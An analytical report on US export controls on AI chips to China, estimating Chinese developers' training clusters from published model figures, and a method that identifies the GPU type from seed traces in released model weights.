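By this point the main obstacle was Chinese policy. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Beijing was deciding on imports case by case and that most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, the chips kept outside are in Hong Kong, which lacks the power supply to run them. James puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, which does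 not match the committee's figures for Tencent or Alibaba, though the committee's totals combine chips from the two manufacturers.

A US licence therefore sets only an upper limit on how many chips a company received. Counting all 150,000 chips that BIS approved for Tencent would overstate the August deliveries fifteenfold. The 10,000 H200s delivered are still a large addition for a company that trains models, nearly five times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3.

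### November 2026: renting and Southeast Asia

All of these rules applied to the shipment of chips, so a Chinese company could still use Blackwell GPUs in Malaysia over the internet. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley sets out this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* and concludes that US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries where exporting the chips would have required a licence.

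The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that freedom sharply. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, although the agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere outside the United States, if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, gives the threshold as a total of more than 12 million TPP. In chips, that is about:

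- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 H100s, H800s or H200s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333 B200s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 2,368 = 5,068 H20s

The threshold is low compared with what Chinese developers need. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s total 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the limit. Even 500 B200s, about the smallest cluster in Unemployment Labs' estimates, total 18 million. A developer can still rent enough chips within the limit for experiments or a modest inference service.

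Spreading a training run over several sites does not avoid the limit, because the rule adds together the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as one system. Inference is easier to divide, so a developer could in principle run separate copies of its model on 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres, as long as each site kept its total for all such customers under the threshold. How much capacity this allows will depend on how strictly BIS defines a link.

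The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after receiving its chips needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Lawyers at Morrison Foerster say some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable.

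Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show people, are exempt. This matters for ByteDance and Alibaba, which run very large ones. The exemption will also make the rule harder to enforce, because the same GPU can rank videos one month and train a language model the next. An inspector would have to know what the chips were doing as well as who was paying for them.

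To curb smuggling, the rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller meets reporting requirements. BIS chose these five countries because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and tightens the checks on foreign factories that make advanced chips for designers in restricted countries.

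In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, not the bureau itself. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes that China had exploited for years.

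The first response in Southeast Asia was worry about investment. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, told Bloomberg that the rule would reduce demand for AI computing in the region's data centres and that Malaysia would probably suffer most. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, reports his remarks and adds that Malaysia's government was already considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of advanced chips.

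Suppliers seem to have reacted within two weeks. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, a newsletter from the research firm SemiAnalysis, relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not ship existing orders. Operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold. These are second-hand accounts of the first days, when companies had reason to stop everything while their lawyers read the rule, so they are weak evidence of how much capacity Chinese developers will eventually lose. Nanos and colleagues also point out that the rules still have a gap, because Chinese companies may build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

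### Do the controls slow Chinese developers or help Chinese chipmakers?

Several pieces of evidence suggest that the controls slow Chinese AI. Liang Wenfeng said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. When Nvidia replaced the H800 with the H20, the training capacity of each chip that a Chinese company could legally buy fell by about 85%. The requests for 3.4 million chips also point to a large unmet demand, although an application does not commit a company to buying, and companies that expect to be refused may ask for more than they want.

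Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made the best-known case against the controls. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, because the restrictions gave Chinese companies a motive to build their own chips and customers to buy them. Huang is not neutral, since Nvidia loses billions of dollars a year from the controls, but others have made the same point. James argues that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia because Chinese-made chips had already taken over the market.

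Both sides could be right over different periods. The experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the latest restrictions to reduce access to chips in the short term and to give Beijing more reason to develop its own. It is harder to tell whether that added motivation will lead China to produce more chips.

Whether the controls help Huawei grow depends on what holds Chinese chipmakers back. If Huawei lacks customers, every H200 that enters China takes away a sale, so the controls help it grow. If Huawei already sells all the accelerators it can make, and the shortage is in HBM or factory capacity, imported Nvidia chips add to China's total and displace very little. The United States also restricts the HBM and chipmaking equipment that a chipmaker in that position would need. Huang's argument covers only a lack of customers.

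Beijing's conduct since 2025 weakens the claim that American restrictions created the market for Chinese chips. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, Chinese officials discouraged or blocked the purchases, so domestic chipmakers stayed protected from Nvidia even while the United States was willing to sell. Beijing might trust American suppliers more if Washington had never cut off sales. If so, lifting the controls now would not simply bring the old market back.

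Strong Chinese models, often cited as proof that the controls have failed, are weaker evidence than they look. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them, so its success showed that the 2022 rule set a badly chosen limit, not that a developer could manage without good Nvidia chips. Kimi K3 doesn't show that either, if Unemployment Labs is right that Moonshot trained it on Blackwell GPUs. DeepSeek's methods for coping with slow links show that restrictions can push engineers towards efficiency, but DeepSeek published those methods, so American laboratories can use them too, on far more chips.

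There is fairly strong evidence that the controls have made advanced chips scarcer and more awkward to use in China. The evidence that they have sped up Chinese chipmaking is weaker, mostly because China was already spending heavily on semiconductors before 2022 and nobody can observe what it would have built without the controls. There is no reliable estimate of the size of either effect. Developers have never had to work with only the chips the rules were meant to leave them, given legal renting abroad until November 2026 and smuggling throughout.

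### Dating a fleet

The table below gives the best Nvidia data-centre chips that a company in China could legally buy new in each period. The dates apply only to sales. Companies may keep running chips they bought legally, so a fleet in late 2026 can legally contain A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s.

No row includes the H100 or the B200. The H100 only began shipping in volume after the August 2022 letter, so H100s in mainland China are very unlikely to be legal imports. The United States has not allowed sales of the B200 or Nvidia's other leading Blackwell chips to China. The RTX Pro 6000D is a minor exception among Blackwell chips, but its slow memory makes it poorly suited to training large models. Signs that a Chinese model was built with Blackwell chips therefore suggest that the chips were smuggled or rented.

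| Date of purchase | Best Nvidia chips legally on sale | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Before late August 2022 | A100 | None |
| September to October 2022 | Older or slower chips, such as the V100 | None |
| November 2022 to February 2023 | A800 | None |
| March to 23 October 2023 | A800, H800 | None |
| Late October 2023 to early 2024 | No chip of this class | Licence needed, with refusal presumed |
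| About spring 2024 to 9 April 2025 | H20 | None |
| 9 April to July 2025 | No chip of this class | H20 needed a licence |
| August to December 2025 | H20 | US licence; Beijing discouraged purchases |
| January to July 2026 | H20, H200 | US licence; Chinese import limits; very few H200s delivered |
| August 2026 onwards | H20, H200 | US licence and Chinese case-by-case approval; about 10,000 H200s each for ByteDance and Tencent by mid-August |
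| 19 November 2026 onwards | H20, H200 | As above; renting abroad also needs a US licence where a data centre supplies Chinese firms with more than 12 million TPP |

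## Working back from a training run to the size of its cluster

If analysts can work out how much arithmetic a model's training took, they can divide that total by the amount one chip can do during the run to get the number of chips in the cluster. DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model to test this method, and analysts have since applied it to 2026 models whose clusters are undisclosed.

The calculation has two steps:

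- Training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- Number of chips = training FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × run time in seconds)

Utilisation here is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that does useful work.

### The factor of six and the active parameters

Producing a prediction takes about 2 FLOP per token for each parameter in use, as Epoch AI notes in its work on inference. Learning from the prediction's error takes two more rounds of multiplication of the same size. One calculates how the error depends on each layer's inputs, so that earlier layers can be corrected too, and the other calculates how it depends on the parameters. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists all three multiplications, and three times 2 FLOP gives the factor of six.

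The rule doesn't count some of the GPUs' arithmetic as useful work, which lowers the calculated utilisation. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, needs additional operations, and their number grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek also trained V3 with an extra module that predicts further ahead and can be discarded after training. To save memory, the GPUs recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them.

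In a mixture-of-experts model such as V3, only the active parameters, those that a given token uses, belong in the formula. For example, Mixtral 8x7B, an older and smaller model from the French company Mistral, has 47 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active ones, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Each token passes through two of the model's eight experts. The six it skips account for the 34 billion inactive parameters, so each expert holds about 5.7 billion, and the parts that every token uses hold the remaining 1.7 billion. All 47 billion parameters have to sit in memory, but each token needs only as much computation as it would in a 13-billion-parameter model.

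Chinese developers have taken this approach much further. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and its V4-Pro uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion. The model card for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, with each token passing through 16 of 896 experts plus two shared ones. Using total instead of active parameters in the formula would overstate V3's computation 18-fold and K3's 27-fold.

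### DeepSeek-V3, worked in full

DeepSeek reports that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and that this main stage, called pre-training, took 2.664 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The calculation runs as follows:

1. 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3.3 trillion trillion.
2. 2.664 million GPU-hours × 3,600 = 9.59 billion GPU-seconds.
3. Dividing the FLOP by the GPU-seconds gives 343 trillion FLOP per second for each GPU.
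4. An H800's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion, so utilisation was about 35%.

Spread over 2,048 GPUs, the hours come to 1,301 each, or 54 days. This fits DeepSeek's statement that pre-training took less than two months.

V3 was awkward to train on H800s, which helps explain its utilisation of only 35%. Without countermeasures, its GPUs would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating, according to DeepSeek's report. The company's DualPipe scheduling hid most of that delay, but communication still used some of the GPUs' processing capacity.

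Measured against the H800's 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, the same run had a utilisation of 17%, half the 35% measured against the 16-bit peak, because the 8-bit peak is twice as high. Neither peak fits V3 exactly, since DeepSeek ran the largest multiplications in 8 bits but kept attention, the output layer and several other components at higher precision. An estimate of cluster size needs to use the same peak as its utilisation figure. Applying V3's 35% to the 8-bit peak would give a cluster half the true size.

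DeepSeek's figures are therefore consistent with one another and with the hardware. The run would have needed at least 461,000 GPU-hours with the GPUs at their peak 8-bit speed. DeepSeek reported nearly six times that, so its claim doesn't require the GPUs to have exceeded their peak.

This calculation is still a weak test of whether the disclosure is true, because several of the published numbers can be derived from one another. For example, DeepSeek states that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2.664 million GPU-hours. Outsiders can confirm the active parameters from the published model, but they must rely on DeepSeek for the token count and the GPU-hours. If DeepSeek had actually used 4,096 H800s for those 54 days, utilisation would have been 17% of the 16-bit peak, which is low but believable. With 20,000 H800s it would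 have been under 4%, which is hard to believe of a team that tuned its software so closely. A tenfold understatement of the cluster is therefore unlikely, unless DeepSeek also understated the tokens, but the calculation cannot rule out a twofold one.

### The $5.6 million

V3's famous cost of $5.576 million comes from the same table of GPU-hours. DeepSeek added 119,000 hours for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It then multiplied the total of 2.788 million hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

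This is what the final run would have cost at that rent. It is not the price of the GPUs, and DeepSeek states in the report that it excludes earlier research and experiments. Patel and colleagues put the cost of all DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion. That is nearly 300 times as much, mainly because it covers buying everything the company uses rather than two months' notional rent on one cluster.

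Even the figure of 5,000 hours for post-training is incomplete. To develop V3's reasoning, DeepSeek trained it partly on the output of a model from its R1 series, and V3's table leaves out the computing time used to train that model.

### Models from 2026

Few developers have disclosed as much as DeepSeek did about V3. Hugging Face, the site where most open models appear, searched the documentation of its 4,000 most-downloaded models in May 2026 and found that developers seldom say what hardware they used for training.

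Unemployment Labs used the formula in its November 2026 estimates of the size of the clusters that trained five Chinese models. It had already matched the models to Blackwell chips using traces in the models' parameters.

| Model | Developer | Blackwell GPUs, best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
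| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |

The estimates assume 35% utilisation and a run of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. They also assume that each developer trained its model on the kind of chip that left the traces, although the traces are only evidence of where the model's initial values came from. Unemployment Labs estimates the total price of the five clusters at more than half a billion dollars, based on about $70,000 per GPU.

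As a check, Unemployment Labs ran the same calculation on V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 GPUs, close to the disclosed 2,048. The calculation assumed 35% utilisation, which is also what V3's own figures imply, so it was bound to return roughly the right cluster size given the right run time. The check confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether 35% also suits other developers and newer chips.

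### Which assumption matters most

V4-Pro is the best of the five to recompute because *DeepSeek-V4* gives both its active parameters, 49 billion, and its training tokens, 33 trillion. Its training took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times V3's total. The traces suggest that it was trained on GB200s or GB300s. If each GPU has a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second and runs at 35% utilisation for 60 days, the cluster would have about 2,140 GPUs. The table shows how this estimate changes when one input is varied at a time.

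| Change | GPUs needed |
|---|---|
| None (35% utilisation, 60 days, 33 trillion tokens) | 2,140 |
| 20% utilisation | 3,740 |
| 50% utilisation | 1,500 |
| 30-day run | 4,280 |
| 120-day run | 1,070 |
| 14.8 trillion tokens, as for V3 | 960 |
| 40 trillion tokens | 2,590 |

Doubling the token count doubles the estimated number of GPUs, and doubling the utilisation or the run time halves it, so the least certain input adds the most uncertainty to the estimate. For V4-Pro, that input is the run time. DeepSeek has published the token count, and V3 gives some guide to utilisation, but the length of a training run can't be determined from the finished model. A company in a hurry could use 4,000 GPUs for a month, while one with fewer chips could use 1,000 for four months. The range widens further when utilisation is also uncertain. Unemployment Labs' range runs from 750 GPUs, enough for a 120-day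 run at 50% utilisation, to 6,000, which a 37-day run at 20% would need.

The calculation is more reliable for GPU-hours, which don't depend on the run time. At 35% utilisation, V4-Pro took about 3.1 million GPU-hours, only 16% more than V3, because each Blackwell GPU does about two and a half times the work of an H800.

Utilisation on Blackwell could have been higher or lower than V3's. It might have been higher because Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs with fast links, and Nvidia presents it as a remedy for the communication delays that slow mixture-of-experts training. V4's design is at least compatible with faster links, since DeepSeek dropped the rule that had limited each V3 token to experts on four servers. But *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) lists unreliability and downtime among the GB200's problems, and frequent stops lower a cluster's average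 utilisation.

Lower-precision numbers probably don't change the estimate much. V4 stores its experts' parameters in 4 bits, but DeepSeek notes that existing chips multiply 4-bit numbers by 8-bit ones no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek therefore probably couldn't use Blackwell's much higher 4-bit speed.

The type of chip can matter more than any of this. Training V4-Pro in 60 days at the same 35% utilisation would have taken DeepSeek about 5,400 H800s. With Huawei's Ascend 910C, at the 30% utilisation Huawei has reported for large runs, it would have taken about 8,300 chips. Assuming the wrong chip can therefore put an estimate of the cluster's size off by a factor of four, even if the FLOP estimate is right.

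For Kimi K3, the estimate depends more on the number of training tokens. Unemployment Labs' best estimate is equivalent to 2,000 GPUs running for three months or 3,000 for two, which is enough to train a model with 104 billion active parameters on about 22 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the previous generation on 15.5 trillion, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). Over the same two to three months, K3 would have needed 1,400 to 2,100 GPUs to train on that many tokens, or 3,000 to 4,500 to train on V4-Pro's 33 trillion.

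The estimate of 500 to 600 GPUs for MiniMax's M3 can likewise be compared with an earlier model, M2. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that M2 had 9.8 billion active parameters and trained on 29.2 trillion tokens. Repeating that run on B200s would take 280 to 420 GPUs for two to three months, so the M3 estimate implies 1.4 to 1.8 times as much computation, which is a believable increase between generations.

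V4-Flash fits its published estimate less well. Training a model with 13 billion active parameters on 32 trillion tokens in six to eight weeks would take 650 to 870 B200s, which is below the published best estimate of 1,000 to 1,500 but inside the wider range. For all five models, the wide ranges are a better guide than the best estimates, whose narrow spread mostly reflects the assumed run time.

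### What the calculation leaves out

The formula covers only one successful pass through the training text. V3's final run was unusually smooth, and DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model, but it had to do a good deal of work before the run could start.

DeepSeek's tests of 8-bit arithmetic indicate how much compute a single design question can take. The larger of the two test models was trained on about a trillion tokens and resembled the company's earlier V2, which has about 21 billion active parameters. Training it once at each precision being compared would take 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 8% of the compute used to pre-train V3.

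A formula based on the tokens in the training text also leaves out reinforcement learning. In this stage a model attempts problems, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Much of the work resembles inference because the model has to write out a great many answers.

DeepSeek has disclosed how much GPU time this stage took for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3 and released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two runs that each used 512 H800s. R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, took about 198 hours, and R1 took about 80. Preparing example answers for R1 to learn from used another 5,000 GPU-hours.

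| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | about 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | about 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | about 147,000 | $294,000 |

That is about 5% of V3's GPU-hours. The $294,000 covers adding reasoning to V3 and comes on top of the $5.6 million for V3 itself. It leaves out DeepSeek's earlier trials of its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model. Those trials used A100s, and DeepSeek gives no GPU-hours for them.

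The 5% figure is a poor guide to newer models because their post-training is more elaborate. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. The count of 33 trillion tokens does not include any of this training.

Outsiders can sometimes measure the missing work through a developer's accounts. Epoch AI compares what MiniMax and Zhipu reported spending on computing with the estimated cost of their final runs. The periods match only roughly. For MiniMax, Epoch AI compares spending from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 with the cost of models released in 2025, reasoning that a developer pays for a model's research some months before release. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish no comparable accounts, so an analyst would have to apply another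 company's ratio of computing spending to final-run cost.

A training estimate does not include the GPUs a developer uses to serve users. A developer with a popular chatbot and one with no customers could train identical models on identical clusters.

### From the cluster to the fleet

A training run sets a minimum for the number of GPUs its developer had access to. If DeepSeek's disclosure is accurate, the company had access to at least 2,048 H800s for about two months in 2024, and the R1 paper shows that it was also using A100s. The best estimate for V4-Pro implies access to between 5,000 and 6,000 H100e in Blackwell GPUs, provided the chips that left the traces were also used for the training.

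The calculation sets no upper limit on the fleet's size, and it doesn't show that the fleet was larger than the cluster. Over a full year, 2,048 H800s supply 17.9 million GPU-hours. V3's complete training would use 16% of those hours and R1's disclosed stages less than 1%, which leaves plenty for experiments and a modest chatbot service.

Adding up the clusters estimated for different models can count the same GPUs more than once, since one set can train several models in turn. DeepSeek's V4 models may be an exception. The traces in V4-Flash match the B200 or B300 and those in V4-Pro match the GB200 or GB300, which suggests two separate clusters. If DeepSeek had both at once, the best estimates add up to 3,000 to 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, but it could also have rented one after the other.

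A training run also doesn't show who owned the chips. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports the US government's account that Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. The 2,000 to 3,000 GPUs estimated for K3 could have come from either source or both.

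## Identifying the chip from traces in a model's weights

A model's published parameters, or weights, can carry traces of the chip that generated their starting values. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published a method for identifying the chip from these traces. He used it to match six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips.

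Knowing the type of chip removes one of the largest errors in estimating a training cluster, but Hugging Face found no public evidence of which chips were used to train more than 40% of its most-downloaded models. US officials and journalists had already said that DeepSeek and Moonshot were using Blackwell GPUs, but published no technical evidence. In the week of DePue's report, an analyst at the research firm Omdia told AFP that Chinese developers still trained on Nvidia's best chips, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

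### How a chip leaves a trace

Every weight needs a starting value before training begins. Developers normally get these values from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but depends only on its settings and an initial number called the seed. Engineers can therefore repeat an experiment exactly by reusing the same seed and settings. PyTorch, the software DePue studied, uses a generator called Philox.

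A GPU divides the work of filling billions of weights among threads that run in parallel. Each thread places numbers from its own list, which depends on the seed, at regular intervals. With 100 threads, thread 1 fills positions 1, 101, 201 and so on. A chip with a different number of threads puts the same numbers in different places.

As a toy example, suppose one chip has three threads, another has four, and each chip fills twelve positions from the same seed. Thread A's list begins A1, A2, A3, thread B's begins B1, B2, B3, and so on.

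| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | A4 | B4 | C4 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | D3 |

The two chips agree only on the first three positions. Suppose that training changes every weight except those in positions 5 and 9. An analyst who knows the seed can recreate all the lists and look up the two unchanged weights. The chip had three threads if they are B2 and C3, and four if they are A2 and A3.

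On a real GPU, the number of threads depends on how many streaming multiprocessors, or cores, the chip has. PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per core when it fills a large enough array. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) gives the resulting thread counts for every chip in this table except the H20.

| Chip | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 78 | 159,744 |
| H100 SXM, H800, H200 | 132 | 270,336 |
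| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

If an H100 and a B200 each filled an array of 100 million weights from the same random seed, the first 270,336 values (0.27% of the total) would be identical, and almost none of the later ones would match.

A match with 132 cores doesn't show which Hopper chip a developer used, because the H800, the H100 SXM (the version for servers with NVLink) and the H200 all have 132. Of these, only the H800 was ever freely on sale in China. Unemployment Labs relies on the developers' own disclosures to list DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 as H800 models.

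The H20's count of 78 cores comes from third-party hardware listings, so it is less certain than the other chips' counts. If it is right, an H20 leaves a different trace from the faster Hopper chips, and a model that matches 132 cores did not start on H20s. Among Blackwell chips, the trace can't distinguish a B200 from a B300, or a GB200 from a GB300, because the chips in each pair have the same number of cores. This matters less for a fleet estimate, since a B300 counts as only about 10% more H100e than a B200.

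### Finding the seed and the core count

Training changes most weights a lot but barely changes some. A language model keeps a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and the rows for tokens that never appeared in its training text stay almost exactly as the generator set them. Other weights keep what Unemployment Labs calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values.

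In *SeedPrints*, researchers at the National University of Singapore and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen had already shown that an untrained model's random weights make it favour some predictions over others (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They also found that these biases persist through training well enough to identify the seed behind a trained model. Their method uses predictions and doesn't identify chips, so it supports only the first step of DePue's argument.

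DePue knew neither the seed nor the thread count, so the search had to find both:

1. Choose a seed and a thread count, and generate the starting weights they would produce.
2. Measure how closely those values match the traces in the published model.
3. Repeat for other combinations and keep the best match.
4. Test that combination, without adjusting it, on weights that played no part in the search.

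The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, so some wrong ones will fit fairly well by luck. The last step guards against choosing one of these by checking the fit on new weights, where only the true combination should still fit.

DePue reports the strength of each match in sigma, or standard deviations, which measure how far a result lies from the average expected by chance. For example, 10,000 tosses of a fair coin give 5,000 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Getting 5,100 heads is 2 sigma above the average, which is only mildly unusual. Getting 5,400 is 8 sigma above it, and chance would produce a result at least that high about once in 1,600 trillion sets of 10,000 tosses.

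Unemployment Labs expects the best accidental match among 6 trillion combinations to reach about 8 sigma. This is slightly cautious, because the best match would be a little above 7 sigma if the variation followed a normal bell curve. The strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest test in the report reaches 20 sigma. In the coin example, 49 sigma would mean 7,450 heads.

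Faint traces can produce such large sigma values because a model has so many weights. The sigma value of a small correlation is roughly the correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of values compared. A correlation of 0.01, too weak to detect in a small sample, reaches about 49 sigma across 24 million weights.

Chance does not plausibly explain any of the six matches. But a high sigma value does not rule out a systematic error, such as mistaking one chip for another that arranges its numbers in the same way.

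### Which models match Blackwell

Each of the four developers has an earlier model that matches Hopper and at least one newer model that matches Blackwell.

| Developer | Latest listed Hopper model | Blackwell model | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 |
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 152 |
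| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | 148 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 |

The six models may represent only five training runs. Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as K3, so it may be K3 with more post-training. If so, it would be a mistake to count a separate cluster for it.

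Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code six weeks before K3. Most of the model comes from weights that Moonshot created on Hopper chips, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Since K3 matches the GB200 or GB300, Moonshot seems to have had access to both kinds of Blackwell hardware by mid-2026.

K2.7-Code also shows why a Hopper match is weak evidence that a developer lacks Blackwell GPUs. A new model built on old weights keeps the traces of the old chip. If Moonshot had not added a newly created part, K2.7-Code would have looked like a Hopper model, whatever chips the company used to train it further.

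The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. Those companies may have no Blackwell GPUs, may use them only for inference, or may have used them to continue training older models. They could also have newer models whose weights are private, which this method cannot examine.

The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", meaning large systems of chips designed specifically for AI. DePue found no Nvidia trace in the model's published weights. This is consistent with Meituan's account, but failing to find a trace doesn't establish what hardware the company used.

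### Tests on known models and real chips

DePue also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the results agreed with the disclosures every time. One of them, Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra, matches 152 cores, and its technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training. The sample is small, though, and a method that was wrong one time in ten would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time.

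*Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes the more direct test of running PyTorch on real chips and comparing the output with the published models. On a B300, standard PyTorch reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of those matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce the same values. For Kimi K3, DePue used the recovered seed on a GB200 and reproduced all 13 rows that had survived training.

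An exact match across hundreds of rows is hard to explain unless DePue found the right seed and layout for V4-Flash. The evidence for K3 covers fewer rows, though each row contains many numbers. For the other four models, the evidence comes from the statistical search.

### Could the chips have been AMD's?

DePue identified one other chip that can produce the same arrangement, AMD's MI300X, which also needs a US licence for export to China. He confirmed that an MI300X running with only 148 or 152 of its processing units active reproduces the Blackwell layouts. The GB200 test on Kimi K3 therefore doesn't by itself rule out AMD.

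To tell the manufacturers apart, DePue used tiny differences in how their chips carry out one of the calculations. The test found 377 values in V4-Flash for which Nvidia and AMD hardware would give different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases, AMD's in none, and neither in the other 14.

The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. That is reasonable, although 152 is less arbitrary than it looks, since it is exactly half of the MI300X's 304 units. Still, it would be odd for Moonshot and Ant Group both to have chosen that setting when the GB200 has 152 cores by default. If they did, they still had access to chips that need a US licence, but an estimate of their fleets would have to use the MI300X's speed instead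 of Blackwell's.

### From the starting weights to the fleet

The traces show which kind of chip created a model's starting weights. Creating those weights is a negligible part of a training run, so a developer could in principle create them on a few Blackwell GPUs and then train the model on other chips.

This is probably not what happened. A training program normally creates the weights on the chips it is about to use, and moving a model of more than a trillion parameters to another kind of hardware would be extra work for no obvious benefit. The traces also matched the training hardware that developers disclosed for the 24 known models. Developers therefore probably used Blackwell GPUs for at least a large part of the six models' training. Unemployment Labs says, more cautiously, that the traces support this inference but don't prove it. Its cluster size estimates depend on the inference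 being right.

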